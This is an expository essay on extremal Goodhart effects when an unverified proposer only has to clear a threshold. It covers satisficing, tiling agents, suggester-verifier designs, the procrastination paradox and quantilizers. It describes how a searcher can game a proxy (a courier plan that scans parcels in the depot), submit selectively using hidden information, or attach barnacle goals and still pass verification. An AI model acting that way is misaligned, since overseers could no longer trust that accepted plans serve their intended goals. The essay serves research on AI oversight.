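# Extremal Goodhart effects when a strong searcher must only clear a threshold

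## Background: threshold criteria, search and Goodhart effects

An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when selecting for a measurable proxy leads to unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Most discussions of the effect concern systems that maximize the proxy, but it can also occur under a milder rule, where a system accepts any option that meets a fixed threshold.

Suppose a courier firm uses software to plan its morning round. A checker accepts any plan with a valid proof that the delivery log will show at least 20 parcels delivered by noon, and a separate search program looks for such plans. One morning the search program submits a plan in which the driver scans 21 parcels as delivered in the depot yard and then parks the van. The proof is correct, so the checker accepts the plan, even though no customer gets a parcel.

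### Notation, and what a proof settles

The formal value U, also called the proxy, is the number in the log. The intended value V is the number of parcels that reach their customers, and the error is X = U - V. The yard plan has U = 21, V = 0 and X = 21. An ordinary round that logs 22 parcels and leaves one at the wrong door has U = 22, V = 21 and X = 1. The threshold c is 20, and the accepted set contains every plan s with U(s) ≥ c that the checker can confirm, including both of these.

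The search program is the proposer, and nobody has verified how it works or what it tends to propose. The checker is the verifier, and it is the only part the firm has to trust. Research on "tiling" agents, which approve their successors by proof, divides the work the same way, and some papers in that field call the proposer a suggester.

A proof that U(s) ≥ c rules out every plan that falls short on the log. For the intended value it gives only

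V(s) = U(s) - X(s) ≥ c - X(s),

which is worth nothing without a ceiling on X. If someone could show that X is at most b for every plan in the accepted set, V ≥ c - b would follow. Past records do not supply such a ceiling. They may show that X rarely went above 2, but that is a fact about the plans that human dispatchers used to write. A stricter proof checker does not help either, since the proof was never at fault. Nor does a higher threshold, taken alone: the driver can scan 30 parcels in the yard as easily as 21.

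### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited information and computing capacity set an "aspiration level" and take the first option they find that meets it, rather than searching for the best one. This strategy is now known as satisficing. In one of his examples, a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and receives offers one at a time, so he cannot compare them all and pick the highest. In *Satisficing* (2022), Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs surveyed more than sixty years of work on the strategy and concluded that it typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, but can do very well under uncertainty.

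Simon's threshold applies to the chooser's own pay-off, so an option that clears it is satisfactory by definition. The courier firm has no such assurance, because its threshold applies to U.

In AI safety, the appeal of satisficing comes from worry about maximizing. The abstract of Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers (agents that pick at random from the top fraction of options), reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that maximizes its stock-market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A satisficer, unlike a maximizer, seems to have no reason to go further once it reaches its target. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer that aims for an expected nine paperclips. It can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten, without turning the universe into paperclips or counting its ten over and over.

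Armstrong did not think this made satisficers safe. For an agent that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be an easy way to reach the target, and nothing in the rule forbids it. The wiki page *Mild optimization* gives a simpler example, in which an AI must paint one car pink. Suppose the rule accepts any policy with at least a 0.95 probability of producing a pink car. A modest plan with a tin of paint passes, but so does a plan that consumes vast resources to push the probability to 0.99999999. *Defining a limited satisficer* likewise calls the concept "underdefined", since many pathological behaviours fit it. A commenter under Armstrong's post compared a certain 20 paperclips with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. Another replied that a satisficer with a target of nine would be indifferent between them and would need a tie-breaker, which in the courier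 firm is the proposer.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people rely on it to control outcomes. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses and illustrates each with a basketball example. Height is the proxy for ability in every example except the causal one, where ability is the proxy for height.

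In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy U also selects for high noise X. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6′3″. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between the proxy and the goal breaks down at unusual values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy by means other than improving the goal, or mistakes the direction of cause, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own purposes, as when an aspiring professional lies about his height.

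*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this grouping, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that the regressional case is far from what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because regressional Goodhart is by far the mildest of the four types. When noise is the only problem, *Goodhart Taxonomy* still recommends the option with the largest proxy value, which remains the best bet even though it will turn out worse than its proxy value suggests.

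Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, put the four effects into a common formal setting based on a threshold criterion. A regulator cannot see the true goal G(s) of a state s, so it picks a number c and permits the state when a proxy M(s) ≥ c. In the notation above, M is U, G is V and the permitted states are the accepted set. They hold that this restriction alone creates enough selection pressure for regressional and extremal effects, even though nobody in the model maximizes anything. Causal effects also require the regulator to intervene, and adversarial effects require a second agent.

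### The two forms of extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal effect by its source. Under *model insufficiency*, one relation between U and V holds everywhere, but the designers have only a simplified version, which is nearly right for the ordinary cases they fitted it to. Selection then moves to cases where the missing parts matter. Their example is a curve approximated by a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small over the observed range. As an invented numerical example, suppose the true relation is V = U - U³/1000. Anyone who observes only values of U up to 5 sees an error of at most 0.125 and will reasonably conclude that V = U. The error is 8 at U = 20 and 64 at U = 40, where V is -24. Better data or a richer model could in principle have caught this, since the cubic term was present in the observed range.

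Under *change in regime* the relation itself differs between regions, and a perfect fit to the observed region does not help. Their simple model has a breakpoint a:

- V = U - x₁ where U ≤ a
- V = U - x₂ where U > a

(Manheim and Garrabrant write the two corrections as additions; the signs here match X = U - V.) Designers who have seen only cases below a can know x₁ exactly and still know nothing about x₂. When the threshold c lies above a, the whole accepted set falls in the region they know nothing about. Manheim and Garrabrant give two physical cases. An anemometer may read too low in winds beyond its design tolerance, so the measured speed stops tracking damage there. The relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, however well someone has learned it near the ground.

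A worked example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* shows why extremal Goodhart effects are so hard to detect in ordinary data. U and V are positively correlated normal variables, but only points with U² + V² < n are possible. Suppose n = 100, each variable has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation is 0.8. At U = 5 the typical V is 4, as the correlation predicts. Past U of about 7.8, the boundary forces V below the predicted value, and a threshold of c = 9.9 on U leaves only points with V between about -1.4 and 1.4. Points that far out are so rare in natural samples that the measured correlation stays at 0.8. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the extremal effect especially scary because the proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization.

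The yard plan fits these models imperfectly. Its score of 21 is not extreme, since an honest round can score 22, but it is an unusual kind of plan. X therefore depends here on the whole plan and not on U alone. This means that a low threshold does not keep a strong searcher to familiar kinds of plan. One could also classify the yard plan as causal Goodhart, since the driver changes the log by a route that bypasses the customers. Demski and Garrabrant find the same ambiguity in agents that seize control of their own reward signal, and they leave open whether such cases are extremal, causal or a separate type.

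### Heavy tails and KL divergence

The accepted plans are likely to be worse when large errors are more common, and two concepts from probability theory make this precise.

A random quantity X has a *light* upper tail if some exponential curve bounds the probability of extreme values, meaning that there are positive numbers K and t such that P(X > x) ≤ K·e^(-tx) for every x. It has a *heavy* upper tail if no such K and t exist. Adult height is light-tailed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was little more than one and a half times as tall as an average man. Personal wealth behaves like a heavy-tailed quantity, with the richest people holding many thousands of times the average.

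The test concerns only the far end of the distribution, so moderate values can mislead. Compare a heavy tail, P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1, with a slow exponential, e^(-x/10). At x = 50 the heavy tail gives 0.0004 and the exponential about 0.007, so the exponential looks more dangerous. At x = 200 the heavy tail gives 0.000025 and the exponential about 0.000000002. A sample with no values above 50 would not be enough to tell which kind of error a designer faces.

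KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q. In this setting Q is usually the baseline distribution, meaning the mix of options that a trusted, unoptimized process would produce. Draw an option from P, ask how many times likelier P makes it than Q does, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) · ln( P(s) / Q(s) ).

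The KL divergence of P from Q, measured in nats, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and infinite if P ever produces something that Q never would. When it is small, an observer would need many draws to tell the two apart. A coin that always lands heads diverges from a fair one by ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If a trusted dispatcher's ordinary habits yield an acceptable plan one time in a hundred, then keeping only the acceptable plans, in the dispatcher's own proportions, gives a distribution that diverges from the dispatcher's usual one by ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

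### Three kinds of searcher

The threshold fixes the accepted set, and the searcher decides which member of it becomes real. Searchers differ a good deal in this respect.

One kind of searcher draws at random from the accepted set. The expected result is then the average V of the set, and terrible plans do little harm if they are rare enough. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. But how rare the terrible plans are depends on how the draw weights each plan. There are as many orders in which to scan 21 parcels in the yard as there are orders in which to deliver them, so a draw that gives every possible plan the same chance might return a sham round, with parcels scanned but not delivered, about as often as a real one. A draw that weights plans by how often a dispatcher would choose them would almost never return the sham.

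A second kind returns the first acceptable option it finds, or the cheapest. Simon saw that the result of such a rule is hard to predict when nobody knows the order of search. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without looking for another, so an observer who doesn't know the order in which the player examines moves cannot tell which mate it will be. The order matters a great deal for the courier firm because the yard plan needs no fuel or route, so a search that starts with cheap plans finds it early. The searcher returns this sham because faking the score costs less than earning it, not because it aims to harm customers. Armstrong's self-rewriting satisficer goes wrong in a similar way, by taking the easiest route to its target.

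The remaining kind of searcher has its own aims and chooses among the accepted plans to serve them. The average value of those plans then doesn't predict the value of the one it submits. It may choose the one plan in a billion that suits it, so V can be as low as the worst accepted plan allows. Demski and Garrabrant describe a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money, and which proposes plans that seem only to make money but in fact destroy the world to make more. They argue that a sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, so even a search with no aims can return a plan that implements one, without anyone having built an adversarial searcher on purpose.

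*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests a defence against such adversaries that conflicts with using a threshold, which is to optimize very hard for a single simple measure. Suppose the goal is to reach Mars. A complicated search for any plan that is likely to succeed may return one that builds a superintelligence, which gets people to Mars and also kills them. If the search instead optimizes very hard for arriving as fast as possible, a plan with unnecessary additions should lose to the same plan without them. Under a threshold, the plan with additions passes as long as it still scores c. Garrabrant does not recommend the defence with any confidence, and the fastest trip to Mars would probably involve accelerations that no passenger could survive, which is extremal Goodhart again.

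## What tiling-agent criteria prove, and what they leave to the proposer

Plans with unwanted additions also cause trouble in the more formal study of AI systems that rewrite themselves or build their own replacements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked how such a system could keep its goal from one version to the next. They called an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A later project description, *seeking collaborators*, gives a more general definition, in which a set of properties tiles if its presence in both the old agent and the new one guarantees that no self-modification will change it.

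### Acting only on a proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G, a statement in formal logic about what happens in the world. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof that b leads to G:

T ⊢ (b → G).

Here ⊢ means "proves", and T is a theory, a set of axioms and rules of inference such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. This is the simplest form of threshold criterion. U is 1 if G comes true and 0 otherwise, the threshold is 1, and the agent accepts every action for which it can find a proof. The rule doesn't rank them.

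Building a successor is also an action, but the parent cannot check its consequences one by one. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, studied how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent later versions of itself. Their abstract calls the basic difficulty the Vingean principle. If an agent could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart. The parent therefore has to reason abstractly about the successor's choices. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts the easier task of endorsing a single judgement that another agent has already made with the parent's task of affirming in advance that every judgement its successor might make will be correct.

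The parent also can't guarantee that the successor will find anything useful to do, because the successor's search for proofs may fail. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's condition for building a successor allows for this by requiring the parent to prove only that, whatever the successor does, either nothing happens or G is achieved.

Even a successor that never acts satisfies this condition. If a successor does act, the condition guarantees G but doesn't determine which of the many ways of reaching G the successor will use.

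The parent needs to prove that whatever the successor does leads to G. The successor acts only when it has a proof in T that its action leads to G, so the parent can reach this conclusion if it can show that whatever T proves is true. It cannot show this if it also reasons in T. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, implies that a consistent theory can prove "if this statement is provable in the theory, it is true" only for statements that it already proves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle, and much of the technical work on tiling agents tries to get around it. Even when the parent's argument succeeds, it relies only on the successor's rule for accepting actions, so it gives the same assurance for every action that the rule admits, good or bad.

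### The barnacle

Suppose the unverified part of the agent proposes a successor that acts only when it can prove both G and some further statement B. Anything that leads to "G and B" leads to G, so the parent has its proof and builds the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call B a barnacle because it clings to the goal. The parent did not require B, which the unverified part chose.

In the courier firm, G might be "the log shows at least 20 parcels delivered by noon". If B is "the van ends the morning facing north", adding it does almost no harm. But B could also be "the van never leaves the depot". Then the only plans that satisfy both statements are sham rounds like the one in the yard, and the parent's proof is still valid. A barnacle that contradicts G also passes, because the successor will never find a proof that an action achieves both, so it does nothing, which the criterion allows.

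Extra conditions like B, called barnacles, also accumulate. The new agent will build a successor only if it can prove that either nothing happens or both G and B hold. It can add a condition C, and its successor can add another, but none of them can drop B. The set of acceptable outcomes can therefore shrink with every generation even though every proof is correct.

Requiring the successor's stated goal to be exactly G rules out adding B to that goal. But a successor whose stated goal is G can still contain a search program that only submits actions that also bring about B. These actions come with valid proofs of G, so they pass the verifier. From outside, the successor behaves like an agent that pursues "G and B".

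The remaining option is to write everything that matters into G, so that no harmful B is compatible with it. The designers would then need a formal statement of the intended value. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) wrote in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, their slides on an attempt to build a tiling agent in software, that proofs about AI in general were "premature" because the specifications were still unclear.

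### A proposer that has seen the coin

The barnacle doesn't affect the formal goal, since G still comes true whenever the successor acts. When the criterion concerns expected utility, the formal value can also fall short, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show with an example involving a coin.

An agent accepts any action whose expected utility is at least 20. One action pays 50 if a coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. Its expected utility is 25 if the coin lands heads three times in eight, and 30 if the coin is fair. Both exceed 20, so a proof that the action meets the threshold is correct given the agent's information. But the proposer has already seen the coin and submits the action only when it shows tails, so the agent gets 10 every time it accepts.

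The result can be half of the required amount even when the goal is correct and the pay-offs are exactly what the designers want, with an error X of zero throughout. The agent calculated the action's average pay-off over all tosses, when it should have calculated the average over the occasions when the proposer submits the action. Over 800 tosses the coin lands heads about 300 times and tails about 500. A proposer that submitted the action every time would earn the agent 300 × 50 + 500 × 10 = 20,000, or 25 a toss. The selective proposer submits it only on tails, which earns 500 × 10 = 5,000, or 10 for each acceptance. A used-car buyer has the same problem, because the average car of a model may be worth the price, but the seller knows the condition of the particular car on sale.

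In principle, the agent could treat each submission as evidence about the coin. But it would then need to know when the proposer submits and when it doesn't, and the design was attractive because nobody had to understand the proposer. A cruder remedy is to require at least 20 in every case the agent considers possible, not just on average. This rule rejects the coin action, because tails yields only 10. It would also reject almost any worthwhile but risky action, including an honest delivery round on a day when the van might break down.

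Raising the required average does not help much. If it is 40, the proposer needs an action that yields more on heads. An action that yields 200 on heads and nothing on tails averages 75 with the same coin, but the agent that accepts it on tails gets nothing.

### Mixtures that average exactly the bar

Now suppose that the proposer knows nothing that the agent doesn't and that the utility function is exactly right. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give a case in which the agent still does badly. The bar is an expected utility of 2×10¹⁵, and a plan worth 10¹⁶ is available. The proposer can instead submit a mixture that gives a 30% chance of carrying out that plan, a 60% chance of nothing at all and a 10% chance of a loss of 10¹⁶. Its expected utility is

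0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 - 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2×10¹⁵,

which is exactly the bar, so the agent accepts it. It has accepted a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe when it could have had five times as much for certain.

The mixture in the paper is not the most dangerous one that passes. Let M be the value of the best plan, L the size of the worst possible loss and c the bar. A mixture that gives disaster with probability p and the best plan otherwise has an expected utility of (1 - p)M - pL. It passes as long as

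p ≤ (M - c) / (M + L).

With M and L both at 10¹⁶ and c at 2×10¹⁵, the limit is 40%. The proposer can use the gap between the best available plan and the threshold to take risks or to pursue any other purpose of its own.

If the designers knew M, they could set c just below it. At c = 9.9×10¹⁵, the limit on p drops to half of one per cent. But M depends on what the search can find and on the state of the world at the time. If the designers guess too low, the limit on p stays high, and if they guess too high, no plan passes and the agent does nothing. A higher threshold would help if anyone knew where to set it, because here, unlike in the courier firm, the formal value is the intended value.

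### Meliorizing, and an asteroid

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not regard this form of satisficing as an adequate rule for choosing under uncertainty. They consider an alternative, "meliorizing", in which the agent replaces its current plan only with one it can prove is better. The threshold is then the value of the current plan, so it rises with every swap. An agent that already holds the plan worth 10¹⁶ would never exchange it for the mixture.

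An agent that starts with nothing would accept the mixture, though, because 2×10¹⁵ is more than zero. It would switch to the better plan later only if the proposer submitted that plan and the mixture had not yet done anything irreversible. A proposer with its own aims can instead offer a series of tiny improvements, each with a valid proof, and stop whenever the current plan suits it.

Requiring a new plan to be provably better than the current one rules out very little when the current plan is nearly worthless, as it can be in an emergency. Suppose an asteroid is on course for Earth, the agent has one rocket, and its current plan is to do nothing. Doing nothing means certain destruction, so a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of deflecting the asteroid passes, even if it also gives the proposer control of every factory on Earth. Once the agent launches the rocket, it can't switch to a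 plan with a 90% chance.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left the choice of a basic decision criterion for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities as an open problem.

### The suggester-verifier design

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, made the division between proposer and verifier explicit. Their agent makes an observation o and has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation. A component called the suggester, "intelligent but not fully trusted", tries to improve on the default. It returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof, in a theory such as ZFC, of the sentence

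EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a, and if it is not, or if the suggester returned an error, the agent takes the default action. Kumar and Fallenstein reduce the whole agent to three lines of pseudocode: run the suggester; if the proof checks out, issue its command; otherwise issue the default.

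The agent never has to calculate EU for a particular action. It only needs a definition of the function in the language of set theory, and the suggester has to prove something about that function. Fallenstein and Soares note that the function contains essentially all of the agent's model of its environment, so any mistake in that model carries over to the proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related point that proof-based agents in general must assume a prior distribution over environments. No proof can establish that this assumption is good.

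The condition compares an action with the default, so the threshold changes with the observation. Unlike a fixed threshold, it can always be met, because the default is no worse than itself. Bad news lowers the threshold, and nobody needs to guess what the best available plan is worth. Because the inequality is weak, the suggester may replace the default with any equally good action. A meliorizer would refuse such a swap because it requires an improvement.

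How much the comparison excludes depends on the default. Fallenstein and Soares suggest starting with "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. They connect this with AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The default provides the protection against destruction, but the suggester has to propose actions that are beneficial.

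The default action is almost certainly not destructive, but this does not follow for the suggester's actions, because the condition only requires a plan's expected utility to be at least that of the default. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0, and doing nothing 0.5. A plan with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 0.5, so it passes. If doing nothing were worth 0.99, a passing plan could have at most a 1% chance of disaster. If an asteroid were on the way and doing nothing were worth 0.1, a plan could pass with a 90% chance of disaster, provided it otherwise achieved the best outcome.

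Designers who want to limit the risk can choose a different condition. Kumar and Fallenstein worked in Botworld, a simulated grid world whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. They suggested that "safe" might mean that a particular robot survives, and that the agent might be able to ratchet up a minimum utility requirement. Requiring a particular robot to survive rules out gambles with that robot, however attractive they are on average, but leaves the treatment of every other robot to the suggester. A rising minimum has the appeal of meliorizing, but it can become impossible to meet if circumstances get worse after an increase.

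The formal model rules out the coin trick. Fallenstein and Soares define the suggester as a deterministic algorithm whose only input is the observation o. The agent has also seen o, so the suggestion cannot carry hidden information about a coin. This depends on the suggester having no other source of information. A search program with a network connection, or one that learned from data the verifier lacks, would break that assumption, and "no worse than the default" could then be false even with a valid proof. For example, if the default always yields 12, the coin action beats it on average, but an agent that accepts only on tails gets 10.

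### Replacing the suggester

An agent of this type can also rewrite itself, since the action a may include a change to its own code. Suppose it considers becoming a new agent with a new suggester and a new fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares show that the required proof goes through in three steps:

- The value of the rewrite is the average value of whatever the new agent will do, taken over the observations it might make next.
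- For each of those observations, the new agent does at least as well as its new fallback, because it departs from the fallback only on a valid proof.
- The new fallback does at least as well, on average, as the old fallback would have done now.

Together these steps give the condition for accepting the rewrite. The Löbian obstacle arises in the middle step, which needs the parent to trust proofs that its successor finds later. The first step also includes a term for the chance that the model breaks down, for instance because something interferes with the agent's internal workings, with an assumed value for that outcome.

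None of the three steps constrains the new suggester. The second step holds whatever the new suggester is like, because the new verifier will reject a bad proof from any source. This was the purpose of the design, since an agent that had to verify its own cleverest component could hardly ever improve it. It also means that a rewrite can replace an honest suggester with a hostile one and still pass. The agent is guaranteed at least the value of the fallback, but a suggester that neither the parent nor its designers have examined decides everything above that minimum.

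*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers a more cautious arrangement in which the second agent may think but not act, making it a theorem-proving assistant. The assistant is much easier to trust because the first agent approves its conclusions one at a time. It still chooses which theorems to present, so it would have the same power of selection as a suggester.

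So far the design is also hard to build. Kumar and Fallenstein already had a formal model of Botworld, a design for the agent and a partial proof of its correctness. They estimated that a self-improving Botworld agent would take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools. The work was difficult partly because the suggester's proof has to contain an internal copy of Botworld and the definition of the utility function. That copy can be exact because Botworld is a formal object, but a courier firm would have no exact copy of its city.

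### The button that nobody presses

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013 and Fallenstein and Soares restate, shows that every check in a long series can succeed while the agent never reaches its goal.

An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, which is the default action and is worth 1, or do nothing and choose again at the next step. Its suggester proposes doing nothing and offers this argument. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is just as good as pressing. In both cases the button gets pressed eventually, so waiting now is also worth 1, which is no worse than the default. The verifier accepts this argument. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

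The default was to press the button immediately, so the agent would have reached its goal on the first step if the suggester had returned an error then. A clever suggester did worse than no suggester, even though the criterion's only purpose was to prevent that.

The argument goes wrong by requiring the agent to assume that whatever its later self proves in the same theory is true. Löb's theorem shows that a theory with such an assumption about itself is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that the default is the worst policy. The verifier checked every line correctly, but in a theory that proves falsehoods. In plain ZFC the suggester cannot complete the argument, so the agent falls back on the default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. The difficulty is to let an agent approve sensible rewrites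 without also letting it approve endless delay.

They do not think the paradox is specific to formal proof, since the informal argument needs only enough trust in one's successor. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein found that almost the same paradox arises in it.

One partial remedy is to have each agent trust only successors that use a slightly weaker theory. An agent with theory T₇ can approve a successor with T₆, which can approve one with T₅, and so on, but after seven rewrites no weaker theory is left. A better remedy uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next one is correct about statements of the form "this condition holds at every time t", where a computer can check the condition for each t separately. One such condition is "up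 to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent that uses this sequence can justify rewrites indefinitely.

"The button gets pressed eventually" does not belong to that class, because the agent might always press the button later, so no finite record can refute the statement. The remedy therefore works better for guarantees that the agent will never do some harm than for guarantees that it will eventually do some good. Fallenstein and Soares address the second kind by discounting later rewards and requiring the discounted total for the suggested action to be at least the total for the default.

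Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step from the moment it presses the button, and the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The weights add up to 1, so pressing at once, which is the default, is worth 1. Waiting for one step is worth only 1/2, so a sound theory will never prove that it is at least as good as the default. Waiting forever can also be refuted in finite time, because after two steps the agent has earned nothing and can earn at most 1/4, whereas the default would already have earned 3/4. The verifier can detect delay because the utility function now penalizes it. Designers who don't care when the button gets pressed would have to accept a utility function that doesn't quite match their preferences.

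According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, two later methods, parametric polymorphism and the consistency waterfall, avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, although researchers do not regard either method as the final answer. These methods repair an agent's trust in its successors, but they were not meant to control which acceptable action a suggester submits. The barnacle still passes under them because its proof never depended on faulty logic.

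### Tiling for agents that maximize

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop the requirement that an agent prove its actions meet some criterion. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory. In these theories, roughly, an agent follows the policy that looked best from its starting beliefs instead of choosing again each time it learns something. Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show when such agents do tile.

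This reverses an earlier judgement. The 2015 work on Vingean reflection turned to proof-based agents partly because expected utility maximization, as researchers usually define it, fails to reflect the Vingean principle. The usual definition ranks each option by everything that follows from it, including every later choice of a smarter successor, which the weaker agent cannot foresee. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

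A maximizer has no bar, so the proposer has none of the slack that a bar leaves. The maximizer chooses the plan worth 10¹⁶ over the mixture worth 2×10¹⁵, and it rejects any barnacle that lowers formal value at all. Barnacles that don't lower formal value can remain, because the agent is indifferent between a plan with one and the same plan without it. The advantage also shrinks if the maximizer can't consider every option and relies on an unverified searcher for its list. It then picks the best of what the searcher submits, and a searcher that has seen the coin can still mislead it.

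Satisficing was attractive because it gave the agent a reason to stop, and removing the bar removes that reason. A maximizer in the courier firm would find that the yard plan scores higher than an honest round, since scanning parcels takes far less time than driving them around the city. It would then have the driver scan every parcel in the depot.

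## How the choice among accepted options decides the outcome

Under a threshold criterion the searcher picks the plan, and an example with round numbers shows how much depends on its choice.

### A million plans

Suppose a dispatcher's ordinary habits could produce any of a million plans, all equally likely. The verifier accepts 1,000 of them. Of these, 999 have an intended value of 10, and one is a disaster with an intended value of −1,000. The rejected plans would have an intended value of 0.

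A searcher that picks at random from the accepted set gets, on average,

(999 × 10 - 1,000) / 1,000 = 8.99.

A searcher that picks the worst accepted plan gets -1,000. Both submit a valid proof.

Now suppose the designers raise the threshold so that only ten plans pass, nine of the good ones and the disaster. The random searcher's average falls to (9 × 10 - 1,000) / 10 = -91, while the worst pick is still worth -1,000. The higher threshold has removed 990 good plans and made the random searcher 100 times more likely to pick the disaster. If it had also removed the disaster, the average would have been 10. Whether a higher threshold removes the disaster depends on how the error X is distributed among high-scoring plans.

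### A ceiling on the cost of random choice

Let L(s) be the cost of plan s, which is 1,000 for the disaster and 0 for every other plan. The dispatcher's expected cost is then 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001. Let p be the accepted share, meaning the probability that a plan from the baseline distribution Q passes. A searcher that draws from the accepted set in baseline proportions submits each accepted plan with probability Q(s)/p, so its expected cost is

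Σ over accepted plans of (Q(s)/p) · L(s) ≤ (1/p) · Σ over all plans of Q(s) · L(s) = baseline cost / p.

The inequality holds because no cost is negative, so including the rejected plans cannot lower the sum. The proof assumes nothing about the formal value or the error. In the example, the ceiling is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1 under the original bar and 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100 under the higher one. Both figures are exact because all of the baseline's cost comes from a plan that passes.

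Unlike a ceiling on X, this bound needs only the dispatcher's average cost, which we can estimate from past records. The estimate may be poor, because a dispatcher who made one plan a day would take about 2,700 years, on average, to produce the disaster once.

The bound no longer holds when the searcher chooses which accepted plan to submit. Let k be the largest factor by which the searcher makes any plan more likely than the dispatcher does. The same argument limits the searcher's expected cost to k times the baseline cost. For random choice, k is 1/p. For a searcher that always submits the disaster, k is a million and the limit is 1,000, the cost of the disaster. Knowing p alone is not enough to limit the cost of a hostile pick. Suppose the disaster were one plan in a billion and cost a million. With the same accepted share, the baseline cost would still be 0.001 and a random pick would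 still cost at most 1 on average, but a hostile pick would cost a million.

Even a little hostility can make the average outcome negative. A searcher that picks at random 99 times in 100 and picks the worst plan the other time averages 0.99 × 8.99 - 0.01 × 1,000, or about -1.1.

Designers could choose randomly among accepted plans by having the dispatcher's own process generate plans and submitting the first one that passes. This takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 1,000 under the original bar and 100,000 under the higher one. A strong searcher needs far fewer attempts because it departs from the dispatcher's habits, but the bound depends on following those habits.

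### Quantilizers

In the example, the designers fixed the threshold c and the accepted share p followed from it, so p can fall even if nobody changes the rule. If roadworks make good rounds harder to plan, fewer plans get 20 parcels logged by noon, and the ceiling on expected cost rises that morning.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer fixes the share of plans accepted instead of the threshold. The designers choose a fraction q, and the agent draws from the baseline's top fraction q of plans by formal value, in baseline proportions. On a morning when few plans have a high formal value, it accepts a lower one. The proof above carries over with q in place of p, so the expected cost is at most the baseline's expected cost divided by q. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, picking from the top 10% costs at most ten times as much as following the baseline, and picking from the top 1% at most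 a hundred times as much.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected formal value. Designers who don't know which plans are costly want the ceiling to hold for any cost function, including one that puts all the cost on a single plan. The agent therefore can't choose any plan with more than 1/q times its baseline probability. Within that limit, it does best by giving the highest-scoring plan its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens exactly at the end of the top fraction q.

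In the million-plan example, copying the dispatcher yields 0.00899 on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 yields a thousand times as much. With q = 0.00001 it would yield -91, and the method gives the designers no rule for how far to lower q. A quantilizer also does not guarantee any particular formal value, so it would submit a plan even if all million were useless.

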